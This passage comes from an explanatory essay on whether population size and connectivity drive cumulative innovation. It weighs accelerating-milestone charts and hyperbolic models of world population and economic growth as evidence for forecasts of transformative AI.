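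Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people whose net-making got worse could practise more or accept a smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools stop working when one part is missing. Someone who has forgotten how to make bowstrings has no working bow, and so no use for knowing how to make arrows. They also cite Adrian Bell's fieldwork in Tonga, which measured how well women learned a weaving technique. The women's results followed the Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of *α* and *β* made a loss of skill plausible if the teachers were not good enough.

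Comparisons between societies give mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten groups of Pacific islanders at the time of contact with Europeans. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they measured complexity by counting working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a baited crab trap scored sixteen. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* extended the comparison to 40 groups. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools for getting food and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts.

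Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against other possible causes, such as the risk of food shortages. Two supported an effect of population and six did not. Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the six reuse much of the same data and count the wrong population. The theory depends on how many people share knowledge, and many of the North American groups in these studies traded widely and even used the same shell money. The headcounts are also doubtful. The data set lists 360 people for the Northern Foothills Yokuts of California, while another source lists 3,900.

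Errors like these could hide a real effect, but discounting the unfavourable studies would not make them evidence for one. The case is stronger for farming and fishing societies than for hunter-gatherers. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, and neither of the two supportive studies ruled out specialisation as the cause.

### What happens when people copy in a laboratory

When experimenters set the group size in tests with knots, image editing and virtual fishing nets, people in larger groups, or with more people to learn from, generally kept or developed better skills. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse with paper planes. The researchers asked 543 students to build planes, most of them in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain saw one, two or four planes from the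 generation before.

Planes improved by 1.2 metres over the eight generations when students saw only one, but didn't improve reliably when students saw two or four. The best plane in the larger groups was better at the start, so those students had more to learn from, but students who saw more planes copied them less faithfully. In Henrich's terms, raising *N* also raised *α*. Participants in some of the earlier experiments could choose one successful example and ignore the rest, while Fay's students had to look at every plane. A large group therefore seems to help only if learners can find its best members and concentrate on them. Students who worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.4 metres, so practice helped as much as the best of the chains.

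Recent work has given more weight to how people are connected. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, by Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, links the limited cumulative culture of chimpanzees to contact between their populations. But more contact is not always better. In the simulations in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, accumulation grew with the logarithm of population when everyone was connected. Adding connections reduced the number of different innovations, since people who can copy everyone have less reason to explore for themselves, and the group's average payoff was highest at an intermediate level of connection.

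Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found something similar in 118,348 professional matches of the board game Go since 1600. Openings were most varied when the number of players was moderate. Variety fell more recently, as many small circles of players merged into a few big ones. But variety doesn't measure skill, and players may just have dropped their worst openings.

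### Counting person-years

If progress depends on how many people are thinking and how well they are connected, person-years might be a better measure of time than calendar years. A thousand people living for one year add a thousand person-years. The table gives a rough estimate of the total for *Homo sapiens*, using round numbers for past populations. The number for the time before farming is little more than a guess.

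| Period | Length | Average population | Person-years | Share of person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 12,000 years ago | 288,000 years | 1 million | 290 billion | 14% |
| 12,000 years ago to 1 CE | 10,000 years | 45 million | 450 billion | 22% |
| 1 to 1800 | 1,800 years | 350 million | 630 billion | 31% |
| 1800 to 2026 | 226 years | 2.8 billion | 630 billion | 32% |

The 288,000 years before farming make up 96% of our species' time but only about a seventh of its person-years. The period since 1800 makes up less than a thousandth of the time but nearly a third of the person-years. Half of all person-years have been lived since about the year 1000. With more than eight billion people alive, people now live as many person-years in 35 years as they did in all the time before farming.

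The share from before farming falls to 5% if the average population in that period was 300,000, and rises to about a third if it was three million. The share since 1800 stays between 25% and 35% in either case.

On this clock, the long standstill in stone tools is not evidence that big advances still need hundreds of thousands of years, because very few people were alive then to make them. Similarly, if the field of AI was small for most of its seventy years, most of the work is recent, and the early decades count for less than their length suggests.

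Person-years are still only a rough measure of inventive effort. They include infants, and they give an isolated forager the same weight as a chemist with a library. They also fit some theories better than others. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something new, ten times as many people should produce ten times as many inventions. In Henrich's equation, however, multiplying the population by ten adds only a fixed amount to each generation's progress. If Henrich is right, measuring time in person-years exaggerates how much faster progress should be today, unless better communication makes up the difference.

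### Machines that copy and invent

A count of person-years also leaves out any learning and inventing that machines do. In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued that machines were changing all the basic processes of cultural evolution, which they called "machine culture". As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes their case, chatbots pass knowledge on, recommender systems influence whom people learn from, and AI systems produce new ideas that people can adopt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that human preferences shape language models, which in turn shape what people think.

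The standard example of a machine's invention is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. It had learned from human games but found the move by playing against itself.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues instead compare large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which reorganise and spread what people know. On this view, AI could still speed up progress by connecting people better, but it would not add many inventors. Move 37 is good evidence against applying this view to Go programs, and later ones learned without any human games. Move 37 is weaker evidence about language models, which learn first from human writing.

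*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that groups of language-model agents could evolve culturally, because behaviour varies between agents, can be passed on and may be selected for. These conditions do not guarantee that knowledge will accumulate, since animals with simple traditions also meet them.

Software has one large advantage over human learners because anyone can copy it exactly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both *α* and *β* zero, so the group neither loses nor gains skill. Machines that copied one another perfectly would still need some way to find improvements, such as AlphaGo's practice against itself.

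Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep a strategy that a machine had found. They gave 1,155 people a puzzle in which players chose ten moves through a network and won or lost points on each. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach the largest rewards. Players formed populations of five generations, with eight members in each generation, and from the second generation on they could choose a member of the previous generation to learn from. In 15 of the 30 populations, three members of the first generation were machines, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time that people needed for six.

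Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every later generation, even after the machines had gone. In the other six, people learned it but then lost it. About 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations could describe the strategy in their own words, so many of them were doing more than imitating moves.

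The researchers designed the puzzle so that the strategy was hard for people to find, easy to learn and clearly better. The experiment therefore shows that machine discoveries can enter human culture, but not how often they do. In the researchers' simulations, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system whose discoveries people use without learning to think in a new way. Such knowledge can still add to technology, but it may depend on people keeping the machine.

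Go provides a test outside the laboratory. Beheim found that the mix of opening moves in human games changed sharply in 2018, after strong programs became widely available, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared. This may be because centuries of human play had already found most of the good first moves, and Beheim's main measure covered only the first two moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, whose work Beheim cites, found that the quality of human play improved between 2018 and 2021 and that new opening moves increased markedly.

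## Do evolution and technology lie on one accelerating curve?

Some writers see the recent rapid progress in human technology as the latest part of an acceleration that began with the first cells. They list great events in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the first mammals, stone tools, printing and the computer. They then plot how long ago each event happened against the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall near a straight line that runs down almost to the present.

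The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this chart famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his version, two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Each gap is about half the time between the earlier event and the present. If every gap is half the time remaining, infinitely many milestones fit before the end date, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth.

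### From Meyer's four dates to Kurzweil's 2045

The French writer François Meyer proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman reports that Meyer's evidence from human history was four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about two-fifths as long as the one before, and if that continued, the gaps would shrink to zero around 2190. Meyer explained the pattern with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman considers pseudoscience.

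In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil explained the acceleration by arguing that each stage of evolution produces better methods, which evolution then uses to create the next stage. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and evolution eventually produced a species that could invent. Successful methods also attract more resources, so the growth rate rises. He estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

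For the 2005 book he combined fifteen lists of major events. He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had made by grouping events from thirteen sources. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that a hyperbola fits Modis's milestones much better:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

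Here *t* is the calendar year. The equation gives about one milestone per century around 1830, one per thousand years around 30 CE, and one per billion years about two billion years ago. Korotayev then fitted the same kind of curve to a list of milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got almost the same equation, with an end date of 2027.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in human history alone. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he matched the main developments since modern humans left Africa to a series of dates that converge around 2040, with each interval half as long as the one before.

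| Who derived the date | Evidence | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | His own list | 2004 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Schmidhuber | Human history in halving intervals | 2040 |
| Kurzweil | Mainly trends in computing | 2045 |

Kurzweil calls his end date the Singularity, meaning technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His book discusses the Singularity's date in a chapter on computing power, so the milestone chart supports his forecast but isn't what he derived it from.

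Korotayev expects the milestones to slow down rather than reach a Singularity, just as world population growth followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then slowed. He hasn't ruled out rapid change in AI, however. In a Russian article on the technological singularity, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) examined how likely human-level AI was by 2027–2029.

### How a list can accelerate by itself

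People know much more about the recent past than the distant past, and they divide it more finely. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and the acquisition of spoken language as one milestone, but includes four milestones from the last hundred years or so.

This habit alone can produce the straight line. Suppose someone ignores history and picks one event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 years ago, and so on. The table shows the dates this rule gives for a writer in 2000 and one in 1800.

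| Years before the writer's present | Writer in 2000 | Writer in 1800 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 BCE | 98,200 BCE | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 8000 BCE | 8200 BCE | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1000 CE | 800 CE | 900 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1700 | 90 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1790 | 9 |

Both writers find that each gap is a tenth of the one before, and their points fall exactly on a straight line. The first writer concludes that history is accelerating towards 2000, and the second that it is accelerating towards 1800. If they had picked one event each time the distance to the present halved, the rate would have been 2 / (present − *t*), which is almost Korotayev's equation.

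People don't compile lists of important events by formula, but fading memory can still make a steady rate of events look like an accelerating one. Suppose important events happened once every ten years, and the chance that a compiler lists an event is ten divided by its age in years. An event from a century ago has a one in ten chance of being listed, and an event from 10,000 years ago has a one in a thousand chance. On average, the list will include two or three events from each of three periods: 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, 1,000 to 100 years ago, and 100 to 10 years ago. Because each period is a tenth as long as the one before, events will seem to become ten times as frequent from one period to the next, even though their actual rate never changed.

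Schmidhuber raised this possibility about his own list. He also pointed out that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see 2040. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Europeans began printing books around 1444, reached America 48 years later and started the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

The line's close fit is also less impressive than it looks. A gap can't be longer than the time since the milestone that began it, because the next milestone has already happened. So every point falls below a diagonal on the chart. Korotayev's curve explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but his data span more than eight powers of ten, so the curve would still explain about 98% if every gap missed the line by a factor of two.

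The journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and got a strange result, which Kevin Kelly discussed in his online book The Technium. Kelly objected that the takeoff on such a chart always appears to be happening about now. A reply in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), apparently from Kurzweil, accepted that nobody can validly extend the line, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. It defended the chart only as evidence that change had accelerated in the past. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) added that by "singularity" Kurzweil meant a horizon that is hard to see past, not a point of infinity.

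None of this proves that the acceleration is an illusion. The gaps between Modis's milestones from the invention of agriculture to 1800 roughly halve each time. Extrapolated on their own, they would shrink to zero around 2085, not 1800. But Modis chose these milestones knowing what mattered later. A writer in 1800 would probably have added American independence, the first balloon flights and the French Revolution, which would have moved the end date much closer to 1800.

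### Independent lists and growing evolvability

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked independently and had no source in common. Modis used English-language works, while Panov relied mostly on Russian ones. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and many don't match. Korotayev himself distrusts many of their choices and dates. He began to take the lists seriously only when he found that nearly identical equations fitted both.

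The agreement is good evidence that neither man's idiosyncrasies created the pattern. It is much weaker evidence against a shared bias, which could have arisen because both were looking back from around 2000. Fifteen lists by modern authors have the same weakness. The end date also depends on the method, since Panov calculated 2004 and Korotayev calculated 2027 from nearly the same events.

Modis once asked in print whether the acceleration was only a matter of perception. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he answers that people are unlikely to forget the most important milestones. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that little of importance could have been forgotten. This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts, but it gives up most of the case for a single curve. If the earlier milestones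 hardly affect the forecasts, billions of years of evolution provide almost no evidence about when the curve will end.

A mechanism that speeds up evolution would make the chart more credible. Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, proposed that living things become better at evolving, and tested the idea in a simulation with 2,000 individuals. Each individual had 50 bits whose match to a target determined its fitness, and 50 more that only determined whether the first 50 could mutate. Turney changed a tenth of the target at random after every 8,000 births. Being able to mutate gave an individual no direct advantage, yet the share of bits that could mutate rose from half to about 95% over five million births. The population also gained more fitness between target changes as the simulation went on, so its evolution was speeding up.

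The simulation shows that evolution can accelerate even when selection does not directly favour faster evolution. But the share then levelled off at 95%. Turney thinks it could keep rising if the genome could grow, though he did not test this. The result also depends on how often the environment changes. If it changes too rarely, individuals do better by keeping what already works, and if it changes too often, evolution can't keep up.

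### Tests that don't count inventions

Turney recognised that counts of innovations are unreliable because recent times are better recorded. He proposed three tests that avoid such counts, but did not carry them out. If evolution is accelerating, life should have spread into barren territory at an increasing rate and recovered faster from later mass extinctions than from earlier ones, and species should have lasted for shorter and shorter times before newer ones replaced them.

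These three tests are better than milestone charts because researchers can define the measurements before they see the answer, but they still need care. Barren territory eventually runs out, which would slow the spread of life even if evolution were speeding up. Species alive today have not finished their lifetimes, so including them would make recent species look short-lived. Even if all three tests succeeded, they would show only that biological evolution accelerates, not that technology continues the same curve.

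For technology, Turney suggested measuring how quickly products become obsolete. He also warned that recent centuries may have more innovations because they have more innovators, and wanted to correct for population growth. The rough person-year totals from the previous section allow a simple version of this correction. Between the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and 1 CE, Modis lists five milestones, or about one per 150 billion person-years. Since then he lists seven, or about one per 180 billion. Milestones have become far more frequent per year, but not per person-year. A dozen events can't establish much, but on these figures population growth could account for all the acceleration in the human part of the list.

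### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks the acceleration will end. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and measures the complexity each one adds as 1 divided by the number of years until the next. He expects total complexity to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. The amount each milestone adds would therefore rise and then fall, following a bell-shaped curve.

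In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), which first appeared in 2022, Modis compares an S-curve with an exponential curve. Both fitted the milestones up to the 1990s about equally well, except for the most recent point, which the exponential overestimated. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis saw no milestone of that importance in the first two decades of the century and concluded that the S-curve was right.

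Modis later decided that the arrival of AI in 2023 was a milestone. It came ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the first date predicted by the exponential, so neither curve predicted it well. The exponential did worse overall because it predicted five milestones by 2021. Korotayev's hyperbola also fails if extended, since it implies about five milestones between 2000 and 2026 and Modis counts only one.

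After adding AI as a milestone, Modis fitted the curve again using only the fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire. The curve now peaks at about the present, and he expects the next comparable milestone around 2050. He repeated this view in 2026. The evidence for a peak is thin, because his last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and the slowdown depends largely on the two equal gaps. Kurzweil counts the personal computer as a separate milestone, only fourteen years before the Web, which would split the second 46-year gap.

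Modis also cites world population growth, which he estimates peaked in 1997. He suggests that complexity should peak about 25 years later, because newborns take that long to grow up and contribute. He acknowledges that the match in timing does not prove a cause. The argument counts only people as contributors, so it would be much weaker if machines did a large share of the inventing.

### How much weight the chart deserves in a forecast

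None of these curves gives a reliable date for AGI, because the date depends on when the compiler lived, which events they chose and which formula someone fitted. Even a perfect curve would predict only that something important was due, not that it would be AGI. If AI reaches human level in 2029, that will be a success for Kurzweil's reading of computing trends, but only weak evidence that biological evolution and technology follow a single law.

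The chart does give forecasters a reason not to assume that change will continue at its average past pace. Printing, electricity and computers all arrived within six centuries, and it is implausible that every six centuries of the Stone Age had a similar run of inventions that is missing from the records. Measuring how much faster change has become requires a quantity that does not depend on a choice of milestones. It also has to be compared over equal intervals, because measured rates fall as intervals lengthen. Estimates of economic output come closer to meeting these requirements, although they too are rough for most of history.

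## Does ten thousand years of growth point to another acceleration?

World population is a measure of growth that does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their paper, *Doomsday*, arrived at roughly this formula:

population = 1.8 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)

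Here *t* is the calendar year. In the formula, population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.7 billion | 6.1 billion |
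| 2023 | 46 billion | 8.1 billion |

Population totals stayed fairly close to the formula's curve for forty years, but the growth rate diverged from it much earlier. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 2000 the formula implied growth of 3.7% a year, almost three times the actual rate.

### Where the population curve broke

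In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by population. If growth is hyperbolic, this number falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line, which reaches zero in 2030 if extended, only a few years after von Foerster's date. After 2000 the points curve above the line, which means population grew more slowly than the hyperbolic trend.

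The line doesn't fit the distant past either. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when it switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 goes to infinity in 3130.

This undermines the popular account in Slate Star Codex's *1960*, which claims that economic progress followed a near-perfect line towards the early twenty-first century, so an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have worked out the date. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and output mostly followed population. On Yakovenko's figures, even an economist in 1700 would have got the date wrong by about 1,100 years.

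Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. To keep population finite, he replaces the number of years left until 2030, 2030 − *t*, with √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The predicted fall comes from this choice of formula, which is symmetric around 2030 and so makes population fall as fast as it rose. His data end in 2023, with population still growing, so they support his account of the past much better than his forecast.

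### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993, Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola as the result of feedback between population and invention. One person using an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so twice as many inventors should make everybody's productivity grow twice as fast. In poor farming societies, higher productivity mostly led to more people. If a world of 100 million people grows by 0.05% a year, then a world of 200 million should grow by 0.1%.

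A slightly more general equation covers most of the models in this debate:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or the economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If *B* is 0, size has no effect, so growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, as in Kremer's example. For any *B* above 0, *y* reaches infinity in a finite time, equal to 1 / (*B* × the current growth rate). An economy growing at 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years if *B* is 1 and in 500 years if *B* is 0.1.

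Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 using population figures from a million years ago to 1960. He had adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth rates depended on the logarithms of population and technology, much as progress depends on the logarithm of group size in Henrich's equation. In Lee's model, growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. So feedback from people to ideas can produce an explosion only if it is strong enough.

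Higher output has since become less likely to lead to population growth, because families in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. Higher output can still lead to more ideas by funding research, which is one reason to study the economy instead of population.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Roodman applied the equation to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. He estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

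In half of the model's possible futures starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The date is so close because each doubling of output takes less time than the last. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which cuts the next doubling time to about 68% of the previous one. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the equation holds from there, the next doublings would take 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and so on. All the doublings after 2019 would together take 19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683), or about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

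Roodman's date is thirteen years earlier because his fitted curve was already rising faster than the actual economy. Without the random shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%.

He checked the fit by giving the model only the data before each date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the range of simulations. It seems to have underestimated how sudden the Industrial Revolution was and then overestimated output in the decades after 1990.

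The date depends less on the data than one might expect. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by less, moved the median only to 2043 or 2050. Starting the series a million years ago moved it to 2060, or to 2041 when Roodman used figures for every tenth year after 1950 instead of every year. But in the million-year version with annual figures, humanity had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. Either our ancestors were extremely lucky or one equation can't describe the whole period, and Roodman says the model is surely incomplete.

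### What he makes of an impossible answer

Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite, but he takes the result seriously because ordinary economic theory can produce the same behaviour. Suppose output equals technology multiplied by all other inputs, and both factors start at 1. After a generation of investment both have doubled, so output is 2 × 2 = 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each factor rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the next. In Roodman's simulations, growth can explode even when new ideas become harder to find.

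Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Robert Solow's growth model makes this assumption, which is why its growth settles at a steady rate. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research. This is a good reason to doubt that growth must stay steady, but it doesn't explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady for two centuries.

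Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model stops being accurate some time before 2047, because something it leaves out begins to matter. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and any delay is enough to keep output finite. When he added to the model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that it could grow enormously or crash. If it does grow that much, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

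His colleague Holden Karnofsky makes a similar case in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Machines that could do research would restore the feedback that falling birth rates have weakened, because a richer world could build more of them. The argument depends on machines being able to do research, and ancient population figures provide no evidence about when they will be.

### Hanson's growth modes

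The economist Robin Hanson explains the same history as a sequence of *growth modes* rather than one accelerating curve. Each mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides the past two million years into these modes. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. It barely affects total growth for a long time, until it becomes large enough to determine how fast the whole economy grows.

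| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

If the next growth mode is 144 to 246 times as fast as the industrial one, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson gets a similar figure by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years.

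The late date for industry looks odd. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in his model that rate falls in the middle of a long, slow change from the farming era's growth rate to a doubling every 6.3 years. Growth should therefore have kept accelerating after 2000, but the next doubling took 19 years.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponential curves. In this model, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and a mode with a 58-year doubling time, which he finds hard to interpret, comes between farming and industry. The next mode would double in anything from about three weeks to four years, so the forecast of a doubling in weeks depends partly on which model one prefers.

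Hanson tested both models on the data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The model behind the table, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth and put the change to industry in 2060.

Neither model is much help in predicting when the next mode will begin. If industry lasts for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the preferred model has it ending in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper. If it lasts for as much growth as animal brains went through, it ends in 2072. Counting growth slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson acknowledges that the economy may be near its limits and that no faster mode may be possible. Even so, he thinks that if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, it is hard to avoid concluding that a dramatic change is likely within a century.

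### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

World population figures for dates as early as 5000 BCE are estimates, not counts. Most of this work relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their own early figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted earlier figures. Roodman judges their accuracy using a database that gives an uncertainty of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000.

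Ancient output figures add very little information beyond the population figures used to estimate them. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies population by an income of $400 per person, and fills gaps in the later income figures by assuming that income rose with population. Hanson relies on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes from population growth using a relationship observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's series rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, which would make *B* about 1. This is not independent support for Kremer, because De Long started from Kremer's population figures.

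The estimates for the time before farming are even less reliable. Hanson's series puts the population between 1 million and 500,000 BCE at about half a million, a figure from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the area and population density in that paper and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the larger figure is right, population fell by more than half before farming began, which is hard to reconcile with a hunting mode of steady exponential growth.

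An error in one population estimate can make an acceleration appear or disappear. McEvedy and Jones estimate that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and every 920 years afterwards, so growth became about twice as fast. If there were 300 million people in 1 CE, which is almost exactly the 75% error that the database allows, the doubling times would be about 1,600 and 1,660 years, and growth would not have accelerated.

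### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the most thorough case against the smooth curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He then set aside his doubts about the data and fitted the growth equation to it, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. *B* was not clearly above 0 until he had added dates up to about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made *B* positive for most of the period, but this result depended mainly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

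He also explains why the full record can't settle the matter. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, large economies would still have grown faster than small ones on average. The equation would then give a *B* above 0, even though the growth rate rose only once. To tell a smooth curve from a jump, we have to look for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, where the data are worst.

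Garfinkel leans towards a jump because most prominent economic historians seem to favour one. The Industrial Revolution started in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, is usually thought to have made very little technical progress in the same period. Kremer's theory doesn't explain this well if population is what matters. Farming economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, which put a soft limit on how much anyone could produce until fossil fuels removed it. But coal hardly mattered before the nineteenth century, and Garfinkel attributes much of the growth between 1500 and 1800 to wider trade and to crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes. This also counts against Yakovenko, who links the change around 1700 to fossil fuels.

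The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the early data are too poor to show acceleration between farming and industry, but he prefers the smooth curve. In his comments on Garfinkel's essay, he points out that a model with several separate modes has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks that growth clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, a period with better data. As for China, random events in Roodman's model can shift a takeoff by about 500 years, so it would not be very surprising if one region industrialized a few centuries before another.

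Garfinkel replies that a jump could itself take a few centuries, in which case the rise after 1500 fits either view. He seems to be right. Christiano's point about China is also reasonable, but a theory that allows errors of 500 years is of little use for forecasting the next fifty.

Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but made a different objection. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer's theory implies. Roodman thinks the important question is whether *B* is above 0, since growth still goes to infinity at 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, but it doesn't show that growth followed the smooth curve, because Garfinkel's estimates for the period before 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0.

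Roodman also conceded that growth may well have come in bursts and that all of them may be over. But he argued that this doesn't rule out another burst, and that if Hanson's modes kept coming, each much shorter than the last, they would also lead to something like infinity. Garfinkel largely agreed, reasoning that the growth rate "has jumped up twice" and that on this record alone the odds of at least one more jump are above 50%. Karnofsky reached much the same conclusion, although he thought the case for another acceleration was somewhat weaker if it rested on separate modes.

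### How often does growth jump?

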